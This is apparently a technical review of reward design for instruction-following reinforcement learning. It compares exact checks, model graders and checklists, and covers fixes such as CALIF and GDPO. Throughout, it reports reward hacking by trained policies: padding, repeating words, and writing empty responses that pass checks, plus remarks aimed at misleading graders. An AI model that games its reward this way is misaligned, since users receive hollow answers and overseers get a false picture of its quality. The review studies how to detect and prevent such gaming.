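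Training raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3 SFT, the version of Tülu 3 with supervised training only, from 68.4 to 84.5. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 59.9 to 75.6. The trained Tülu model scored 4.8 points higher than the finished Tülu 3 on IFEval, but slightly lower on the two benchmarks with many soft requirements (42 against 43 on CFBench and 68.6 against 70.3 on FollowBench). Peng and colleagues used IFEval to pick the best checkpoint of each run, which slightly inflates the IFEval scores.

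They then removed parts of the grader. Multi-IF, in the third column, extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in several languages.

| Reward for Tülu 3 SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 32 |
| Code on the hard requirements only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B on the soft requirements only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B on all requirements | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41 |
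| VERIF | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42 |
| VERIF with Qwen2.5-72B as the model grader | 76.9 | 48.5 | 38 |

Adding the model grader to the code raised the three scores by 8 to 10 points, which is the best evidence that the combination helps. But the code-only run is a weak test of exact checks, because it graded less than a quarter of the requirements and only a few types. Pyatkin and colleagues used 54 types and gained 11 points on IFEval from a much higher starting score. Oddly, grading only the soft requirements did at least as well on IFEval as grading only the hard ones, even though IFEval tests only hard requirements. The 1.5-point difference could be due to chance.

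(In the first version of the paper, Peng and colleagues gave CFBench scores about 30 points higher, and the policy graded only on soft requirements led with 73, against 72 for VERIF. The table uses the published version, which replaced those scores.)

### What exact checks add to a model grader

Adding exact checks to a model grader has had more consistent results than adding a model grader to exact checks. It improved IFEval scores in all three experiments that tested it.

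| Experiment | Model grader only | With exact checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 81.7 | 84.5 | +2.8 |
| Weng and colleagues | 65.7 | 69.2 | +3.5 |
| Ren and colleagues (loose scoring) | 67.5 | 71.7 | +4.2 |

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest of these comparisons in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They kept the policy, the 13,000 prompts and the training budget fixed and changed only the reward. A model grader gave each response a checklist score and a score for overall quality, and the full reward averaged these with the share of exact checks passed. Adding the checks to the grader's scores raised IFBench from 19.3 to 21.3 and a writing benchmark from 58.4 to 59.3. Weng and colleagues did not train with exact checks alone.

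Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, removed the exact checks from the curriculum method described in the previous section, so that its small classifier graded every requirement. The score on IFEval fell, and the score on Collie, a benchmark with unfamiliar kinds of requirement, fell from 27.0 to 20.1. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training agents to use tools. Code checks alone worked better than a model grader alone, and the best reward came from a reasoning model that was given the results of the code checks.

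### Training on hard, soft and mixed requirements

Zeng and colleagues used VerInstruct to argue that a precise reward matters more than varied requirements. They trained four models with GRPO on hard requirements only, soft requirements only, and the original mixture. Qwen3-32B graded the soft requirements, and a response received a reward of 1 only if it met every requirement. The averages below cover IFEval, Multi-IF, IFBench, CFBench and FollowBench.

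| Model | Average before | Soft only | Hard only | Mixed | CFBench, hard only | CFBench, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 55.2 | **57.9** | 57.3 | 49 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 62.4 | 64.7 | **65.0** | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 61.5 | **62.4** | 62.0 | 57 | 57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7 | 44.1 | 46.5 | **46.7** | 22 | 25 |

In Zeng and colleagues' table, neither hard-only nor mixed training is consistently better on average, although their abstract says hard-only training consistently outperforms mixed training. Hard-only training has the higher average for two models and mixed training for the other two. No gap exceeds 0.6 points, and the difference over all four models is 0.1. Three of the five benchmarks contain only hard requirements, which favours hard-only training. On CFBench, which has many soft requirements, mixed training scored higher for two models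 and tied for the other two. On FollowBench, the two were within 0.2 points for every model.

The evidence that hard-only training beats soft-only training is much stronger. Hard-only training scored higher on 17 of the 20 individual results, and it raised CFBench scores by 2 to 5 points even though its training data contained no soft requirements. Training on word limits and keywords seems to help with other kinds of requirement too.

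Zeng and colleagues say that the hard-only runs used just 22.3% of the data. But in Peng and colleagues' paper, that figure is the share of requirements, not instructions, so the hard-only set may have contained more than 22.3% of the instructions.

They also see signs of reward hacking in the training curves, because the soft-only policy earned about 4% more reward than the hard-only policy but scored about 2% lower on the tests. But the two rewards aren't comparable, because they come from different graders judging different requirements. A lenient grader would give higher rewards from the first step, whether or not the policy had learned to exploit it.

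In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of requirements in each instruction. Keeping a quarter of them gave a clear gain, and adding more led to a slight decline. Pyatkin and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompts with up to five or six requirements worked best. The results may differ because Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded each requirement met, while Zeng and colleagues rewarded only full success, which becomes rarer with every added requirement.

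### The refined recipe

Zeng and colleagues' best results came from a recipe that keeps some soft requirements. They first train the policy for a short pilot, about five passes over the data, and discard every prompt on which no response earned a reward. Then they limit each remaining instruction to at most one soft requirement. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Training data | Average | CFBench |
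|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 57.9 | 49 |
| Mixed | 57.3 | 51 |
| After filtering | 62.7 | 54 |
| After filtering, at most one soft requirement | 64.8 | 57 |

With the full recipe, Qwen2.5-32B reached an average of 70.6, compared with 65.0 for the plain mixture.

Filtering accounts for most of the gain. Zeng and colleagues say it helps by removing noise from prompts that are practically impossible to satisfy, and they take this as support for precise rewards. But under an all-or-nothing reward, if every response to a prompt gets zero reward, every response also has an advantage of zero, so the prompt can't have trained the policy toward wrong behavior. A simpler explanation is that filtering leaves more of each batch for prompts the policy can learn from, which would help with any grader, precise or not.

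The limit on soft requirements fits their argument better, since their grader missed fewer violations when it had less to judge at once. The limit added 2.1 points on average and 3 on CFBench. However, they did not do a filtered run with only hard requirements, so we can't tell whether the one remaining soft requirement helps the policy or only harms it less than several would.

*STAIF* (2026) trains the policy first on soft requirements with preference pairs, then on hard requirements by reinforcement learning with exact checks, so it never combines the two rewards into one score. *LIFT* (2026) uses a single reward but bases most of it on content requirements, so a perfectly formatted text with no substance receives almost no reward.

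### Does the attention analysis explain the transfer?

Zeng and colleagues measured attention to explain why training on hard requirements would help with soft ones. Attention is the set of weights a language model uses to draw on earlier words as it writes each new one. They compared attention to the request and to the requirements before and after training. On IFEval, the hard-only policy's attention to the request rose by 0.38 and its attention to the requirements fell by 0.46. The soft-only policy's attention to the request fell by 0.40 and its attention to the requirements rose by 0.36. The trends on CFBench were similar.

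They conclude that the hard-only policy has internalized a general skill of following instructions, so it needs to attend to the requirements less. This is possible, but the measurements fit other explanations equally well. If the hard-only policy had scored worse, the same drop in attention could have been taken as proof that it was neglecting the requirements. The interpretation comes from the test scores, so the attention weights can't be independent evidence for it.

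The analysis also compares only two trained policies and leaves out the mixed one, which scored as well as the hard-only policy. If mixed training had raised attention to the requirements, that would count against the proposed explanation. A stronger test would be to change the attention directly and measure whether compliance changes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge having no quantitative measure of the internalized skill and use attention as a qualitative stand-in.

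### What could reconcile the two projects?

The studies disagree most about exact checks alone, which added nothing on CFBench in Peng and colleagues' run but up to 5 points in Zeng and colleagues' runs. This may be because the prompts differed. Peng and colleagues appear to have kept the soft requirements in the instructions but stopped grading them, whereas Zeng and colleagues describe a dataset with hard requirements only. A policy that repeatedly sees "use a formal tone" but is never rewarded for obeying could learn to ignore such phrases. However, when Peng and colleagues stopped grading the hard requirements instead, the policy still improved on IFEval, which counts against this explanation.

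The choice of model grader probably matters as well. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't reason at length, the lead over code checks alone shrank from 9.8 points to 2.2 on IFEval and from 10 to 6 on CFBench. Zeng and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B, which caught fewer soft violations than QwQ-32B in their accuracy test. The weaker grader could therefore have removed much of the benefit that the soft requirements might have brought.

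Zeng and colleagues judged all the soft requirements at once, but so did Peng and colleagues, so this can't explain the disagreement, though it may have hurt both projects' results. The two projects did combine the verdicts differently, since Peng and colleagues average them in VERIF and Zeng and colleagues multiply them. With 6.2 requirements per instruction, full success on the mixed data must have been rare, and the large gain from filtering suggests that many prompts gave no training signal. Instructions with only hard requirements have fewer requirements, so they would be less affected.

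Training length may also explain the difference. Peng and colleagues usually found their best checkpoint within 200 steps, after at most about 100,000 responses. Zeng and colleagues list 600 steps with larger batches, or about 614,000 responses. A policy that trains longer against a model grader has more chances to find the grader's weaknesses, so stopping early may have protected VERIF.

The starting models also differed. Tülu 3 SFT had received only supervised training, while Zeng and colleagues started from finished chat models. A model with less training may gain more from feedback on soft requirements. The only hint of this in Zeng and colleagues' results is that the weakest starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained the most on CFBench from the mixture. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

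### What laboratories use

Developers' published recipes differ as much as the research papers do. For instruction following, the Allen Institute for AI used only exact checks in Tülu 3, while Meta's RIFL used a fine-tuned model grader for every item. The most detailed recent account of combining the two is Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes eight stages of further training on a public base model with 106 billion parameters.

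The instruction-following stage combines two datasets. One has 14,000 single prompts with two to six hard requirements each, all checked by Python functions that a language model wrote. The other has 13,000 conversations, each with a checklist for the last response. The conversations average 6.1 turns, and the checklists average 2.7 items. Code checks the items it can, and a model grader judges the rest, such as whether a recommendation respects an allergy that the user mentioned several turns earlier. Both datasets use the all-or-nothing reward.

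Chang and colleagues drop prompts that the policy already passes more than 80% of the time and prompts that a stronger model can't pass in four attempts. This keeps full success achievable, much as Zeng and colleagues' pilot does, and most of the checklists are short enough for a sparse reward to work.

| Benchmark | Before the stage | After 90 steps |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
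| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |

The largest gain was on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations. The developers saw no serious reward hacking. They did not train on either dataset alone, so their results don't show how much the model grader contributed.

The final version of the checklist includes only what a response must do, and with it the policy's answers became shorter during training. An earlier version had around ten items per prompt, some of them optional, and the policy learned to write long, repetitive answers that touched on as many items as possible.

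## What happens to the qualities that no check covers?

Qualities that no check covers often get worse. A reward for meeting requirements doesn't measure how well a response carries out the request, so a policy can raise its reward while neglecting the request. For example, three bullet points that each read "14 May" would pass all four exact checks for the product announcement. They total under 120 words, number exactly three, give the date and don't use the word "new". They would earn the same reward as a good announcement that passes the same checks.

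Pyatkin and colleagues publish an output much like this from one of their trained models. The prompt asks what price cut would maximize the daily profit of a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more a day for every yuan it cuts from the price. The answer fits on one line (a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan), but the prompt also requires at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords such as "shoulder", and six highlighted sections. The output only repeats the five keywords in bold and doesn't solve the problem.

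Some requirements make a good answer nearly impossible, such as a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. The flower-shop instruction doesn't, since a model could solve the problem and still use the keywords in a long explanation. To see whether such neglect was common, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the request, ignoring the added requirements. On both IFEval and IFBench, it rated the model's responses from before training higher than those from after.

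### How much quality do exact checks cost?

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the loss in five settings. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before answering, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. The training prompts came from Pyatkin and colleagues' project and had one to five hard requirements each.

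On average, the share of IFBench prompts with every requirement met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in all five settings.

Part of this loss could be unavoidable because some requirements are awkward to meet. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the model had already passed, where it had shown that it could meet the requirements with a better answer. One of these prompts asks for an explanation of a Python function in which no word appears more than five times. Qwen3-1.7B gave a short, sensible explanation before training, but afterwards its whole response was the word "config".

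A very short response is unlikely to break a limit on repeated words, and the trained models did write less. The average response from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152. GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions listed depth as one criterion, so it may have given some adequate answers lower scores for being brief. But on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which also grade soft requirements, the trained models beat the starting models on only 14 of 45 scores.

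Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in models from other developers. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 3 models both after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later checkpoint met more requirements but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the exact checks may not be the only cause.

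Three judges rated answers from leading commercial and open models, with and without the requirements. Every model answered the plain requests well. Adding a requirement lowered quality, and the largest drops were among the models that met the most requirements. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its explanation in response to a plain request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

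This comparison shows that a model can score high on IFBench and still give poor answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the IFBench score as its only measure of instruction following. The comparison can't show that training on exact checks caused the drops, because the developers trained their models in many different ways.

### A bonus from a preference reward model

One repair is to add a second grader that looks at the whole response. Pyatkin and colleagues used a preference reward model. If *V* is the reward from the exact checks and *S* is the preference model's score, the final reward is

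$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. A response that fails every check gets no bonus, no matter how well it reads. The table shows results for the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
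|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Exact checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Exact checks and preference model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The preference model restored most of the lost helpfulness but lowered scores by 6.1 points on IFEval and 14.6 on IFBench. The policy kept less than a quarter of its gain on IFBench, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe its instruction following as slightly lower. Some of the difference may come from the training setup, because the corrected run used eight responses per prompt instead of the standard 16.

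The size of the bonus is probably another reason. If *V* is the share of the announcement's four exact checks that a response passes, the formula gives these rewards:

| Checks passed | *S* above 7 | *S* of 7 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 4 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

A well-written text that meets only one of four requirements earns more than twice as much as a dull one that meets all four. A dull text that passes one check also earns less than a text that passes none. The preference model therefore affects the ranking more than the checks do, and like any learned grader, it can be exploited. A smaller bonus might have preserved more of the gain on IFBench, but Pyatkin and colleagues report only this version.

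### CALIF and the missing term

Yoon and colleagues propose a repair that needs no second grader. They start from the question of what an ideal response would maximize. If *x* is the request, *c* the requirements and *y* the response, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximizes

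$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term is high when the response meets the requirements, and exact checks serve as a proxy for it. The second is high when the response is a likely answer to the request without those requirements, and a reward from exact checks omits it. Three bullets that read "14 May" score high on the first term, but hardly anyone would write them in reply to "write a product announcement".

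The policy's original weights can supply an estimate of the second term. Yoon and colleagues have the untrained policy, π<sub>ref</sub>, read the request without the requirements and calculate how probable each token of the response is. The average is

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where |*y*| is the length in tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, ℓ averaged −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22%. After training on exact checks it was −5.91, or about 0.3%.

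Adding a bonus that grows with ℓ raised ℓ to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91, lower than with exact checks alone. The policy had learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, each further repetition is easy to predict, so it raises the average log-probability. Responses grew to 1,677 tokens, and only 18% of their two-token sequences were unique, compared with 71% before training. This loophole exists because the bonus uses an average. Extra text cannot raise the sum of the log-probabilities, which Bayes' rule uses, but a reward based on the sum would favour very short responses.

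Their solution, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), pays a fixed bonus when ℓ lies between two reference values. Before training starts, the untrained policy answers each prompt twice, once with the requirements and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, both calculated from the request alone, are the lower limit ℓ₀ and the upper limit ℓ₁. With *V* as the share of requirements met, the reward is

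$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, the bonus α is 0.1. A response between the limits that meets no requirement gets 0. If the lower limit is above the upper one, there is no bonus, and the response earns *V* unless ℓ exceeds ℓ₁.

A response below the lower limit fits the request less well than the policy's own answer did before training, so it gets no bonus. A response above the upper limit is more predictable than a natural answer to the plain request, which suggests padding or repetition, so it loses all its reward. In an example from IFBench, the user asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The policy trained on exact checks wrote one sentence on the topic and a second stating that every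 sentence ends with an emoji, and this response had an ℓ of −5.05. The CALIF policy gave a full explanation with an ℓ of −0.84.

Averaged over the five settings, CALIF raised the requirement score from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59, just above the starting level. Exact checks alone reached a requirement score 10.3 points higher, so CALIF's gain was less than half as large. On the three benchmarks with soft requirements, CALIF beat the starting models on 40 of 45 scores.

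The table shows what each part of the reward contributes for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Requirement score | Quality | ℓ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Exact checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Bonus that grows with ℓ | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
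| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

A bonus of 0.1 has a large effect even though it is worth less than a single requirement. With five requirements, each is worth 0.2, so a sensible response that misses one earns 0.9, while a string of keywords that meets all five earns 1.0. The bonus therefore mostly separates responses that meet the same number of requirements. If every response in a group passes every check, the bonus alone determines the advantages, and GRPO's normalization cancels out its size. This may be why Yoon and colleagues found that every bonus they tried, from 0.001 to 1, preserved quality.

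A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model was a poorer substitute. It restored quality to 3.98 only at a setting where the requirement score was 23.0%, less than one percentage point above its starting value.

A variant of CALIF replaces the likelihood with a model grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and gives the same bonus to responses the grader rates above its average. The variant had higher quality scores than CALIF but lower requirement scores. Tülu 3 scored 26.9% on requirements and 5.43 on quality with the grader, compared with 29.8% and 5.23 with CALIF. Qwen3-4B with reasoning scored 41.0% and 5.32 with the grader, compared with 43.3% and 4.95 with CALIF. The grader used the same prompt in training as GPT-5.6 Sol used in the evaluation, which probably helped the variant's quality scores. CALIF adds less overhead, since it needs at most one extra pass through a model that training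 usually keeps in memory anyway.

CALIF takes its limits from the untrained policy, so it is better suited to preserving answer quality than to improving it. If the untrained policy answers a request badly, a similar bad answer can still earn the bonus.

### Checklists leave things out too

A checklist with soft requirements would catch the announcement made up of three dates, because it explains nothing to a beginner. But a checklist rewards only what is on it, and none of the announcement's six requirements would stop the policy from claiming that the filter removes viruses.

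In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways that training on a checklist can go wrong. The grader may credit an item that the response doesn't satisfy, or the checklist may omit something that matters. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models that had no role in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results.

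To find grader failures, the panel graded the same responses against the same checklists. A credit counted as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. Gupta and Joshi cite a rise in wrong credits from 39% to 65% of newly credited items, which came from the medical run with the weak grader. In the science run with the weak grader, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again rose by about 25 points.

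The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of the mistakes, the grader gave credit to a response that met only one of an item's two conditions. In about a fifth, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim the item required. Splitting items with several conditions should therefore prevent some of the errors, even with a good grader.

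To find omissions, the panel compared responses from before and after training, first with the checklist and then without it. The results for the medical run with the strong grader were almost opposite. With the checklist, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7:

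| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the overall decline. Even without a checklist, the judges had to rate the five named qualities and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A prompt that emphasised completeness more might have favoured the trained model. However, all three judges separately found that correctness and relevance had fallen.

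A stronger grader reduced the harm but did not remove it. In medicine, one judge's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of items in the checklists caused this. They classified 12,956 items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to items that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Another 8.6% went to items about being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of items the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Added sentences can satisfy more items while introducing mistakes that no item covers.

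The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. They see some support in HealthBench, whose checklists give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoidance, because overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on its prompts. But the balance of HealthBench's lists can't explain the smaller fall, because the model had trained on the original checklists and the judges gave these ratings without any checklist. Training the same model on differently balanced lists would be a better test.

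### Items about what to avoid

The most direct response is to add checklist items that penalize faults. He and colleagues added two such items to every checklist, against odd self-evaluation and cut-off endings. When they removed these items as a test, the policy again wrote overlong responses and remarks meant to mislead the grader. They give examples of this but no scores. They could write the items only because they had already seen the faults.

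A negative item needs enough weight to deter violations. Suppose a checklist has nine items about content and one against unsupported claims, all with equal weight. A padded paragraph that satisfies two more content items but makes an unsupported claim still raises the reward by a tenth. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a prompt in which the grader also sets the weight of each negative item. Breaking the item should lower the reward by at least as much as the response could gain from the content items it guards. In this example, the negative item would need at least twice the weight of a content item to cancel the gain from padding.

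Another option is a veto, which extra content can't offset. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups checklist items and gives each group its own veto, which cancels that group's credit if, for example, the advice delays urgent care. Credit from other groups can still make up for the loss, so the rule reduces the problem without eliminating it.

Putting too much weight on faults brings back the trouble with exact checks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, a response earns credit for each fault it avoids:

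$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is an item's weight, which is negative for a fault, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the grader finds that the item applies. An empty response avoids every fault, so it would score 0.5 if faults carried half the total weight. A policy that did poorly on the content could then score fairly well by writing almost nothing.

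### Looking for gaps before and during training

Nobody can list every fault in advance, but a language model can search for those a checklist misses. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad response that satisfies every item on the checklist. For example, if the question is about the capital of France and the checklist only requires the answer "Paris", a response that places Paris in Asia would get full marks. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the checklist. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the valid items intact. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

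The method's checklists gave the better response the higher score in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for checklists that a model wrote in one attempt. These figures are averages over nine test sets, with ties counting half. Much of the improvement depends on writing actual responses that try to exploit loopholes in the checklist. Looking for loopholes without writing a response gave 71.7%, and writing responses without trying to exploit the checklist gave 72.8%. In reinforcement learning with three different policies, the repaired checklists gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

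A search before training may still miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds checklist items at every training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier one, either the untrained model or the previous step's version. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences within each pair that the checklist doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted items. About eight remain after duplicates are removed.

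Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 1,500 general prompts with human-written checklists. The first two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's responses on AlpacaEval, before and after adjusting for length.

| Checklist used in training | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written, fixed | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
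| With the same general items for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With new items from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With new items from pairs, against the untrained model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| With new items from pairs, against the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The fixed checklist raised the plain AlpacaEval score by 16.4 points but did not change the adjusted score, so most of that gain probably came from longer responses. This fits what Mahmoud and colleagues saw in medicine. The updated checklists improved both scores, but raised the adjusted score by only 2 to 3 points. Adding the same general items to every checklist had mixed results, and did worse on all three measures than adding items drawn from pairs.

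Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to fill gaps. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the items that matter, and the checklist contains only some of them. Let *g<sub>U</sub>* be the policy update that the true reward would produce on average, and *g<sub>R</sub>* the one that the checklist produces. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2}\;\cdot\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

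The error is at most the total weight of the missing items times a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a missing item with the right weight lowers this limit. But the result assumes perfect grading and doesn't cover the case where o3-mini proposes an item that users don't care about.

New items can also target reward hacking. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how the developers of DR Tulu, a model for research questions, kept generating negative rules against tricks the policy learned during training.

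An easier way to change the checklist is to ignore part of it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the items at each training step and scores every response to a prompt on the same remaining items. A trick that satisfies one item therefore doesn't always earn reward. The method can't add missing items, so it protects more against exploitation of the listed items than against omissions.

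To measure the effect, they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score responses to separate test prompts. The table shows Sonnet's scores.

| Training data | Items left out | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

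Leaving items out slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On the science data, stopping ordinary training at its best point, around step 200, would have given a much better model than training for 600 steps with half the items left out.

Finding that point normally requires a stronger grader. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt, have it write responses, and compare how probable those responses are without and with the checklist:

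$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{checklist})\big]$$

A value close to zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could read the list. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's checklist score, while the weak graders' scores kept rising almost to the end. Δ can show when a policy has begun to exploit its grader, but since the panel graded against the same checklist, Δ gives no warning about qualities the checklist leaves out.

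## Can credit go to the requirement and the words that earned it?

Credit can go to both to some extent. Several methods published in 2026 direct credit to separate requirements and separate words, and the paper introducing each method reports that it scores better than the method it builds on. But two of these methods gained little or nothing when later papers retested them.

Of the earlier announcements, A meets every requirement, B fails only by using the banned word "new", E breaks the formal tone, and C breaks both the tone and the beginner's explanation. If these four form a group, their average fractional reward is 5/6, the same as B's, so B's advantage is zero and training on the group does not discourage "new". If the group's average were higher, B's advantage would be negative, which would penalize every word in B along with "new".

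Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, describe two steps that a single advantage skips. *Credit grounding* works out what each requirement contributed to a response's advantage, and *credit resolution* distributes that contribution over the words. If *z<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 when response *i* meets requirement *j*, and the group's average for that requirement is *z̄<sub>j</sub>*, the contribution with *n* equally weighted requirements is

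$$A_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \bar z_j}{n}$$

This version leaves out the division by the standard deviation. All four announcements meet the other three requirements, which therefore contribute nothing.

| Response | Banned word | Formal tone | Beginner's explanation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| B | −0.13 | +0.08 | +0.04 | 0 |
| C | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
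| E | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.04 | 0 |

B's zero combines a penalty for the banned word with credit for the tone and the explanation. Such conflicts are common. When Zhu and colleagues trained on medical and science checklists, the overall advantage had the opposite sign to the credit for at least one requirement in about half the responses (54.6% for medicine and 50.4% for science).

### Normalizing each requirement separately

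To keep the requirements apart, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group before summing the results. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

The paper's smallest example has two responses, each scored with two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response passes neither check, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, whether the other response passes one check or both. GDPO doubles these values when the other response passes both.

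For the announcements, GDPO gives A +2.15, B −0.15, E +0.15 and C −2.15 before the final rescaling. B and E no longer tie. B scores lower because it alone used the banned word, while two of the four responses lost the tone, and dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to a failure that is rare in the group.

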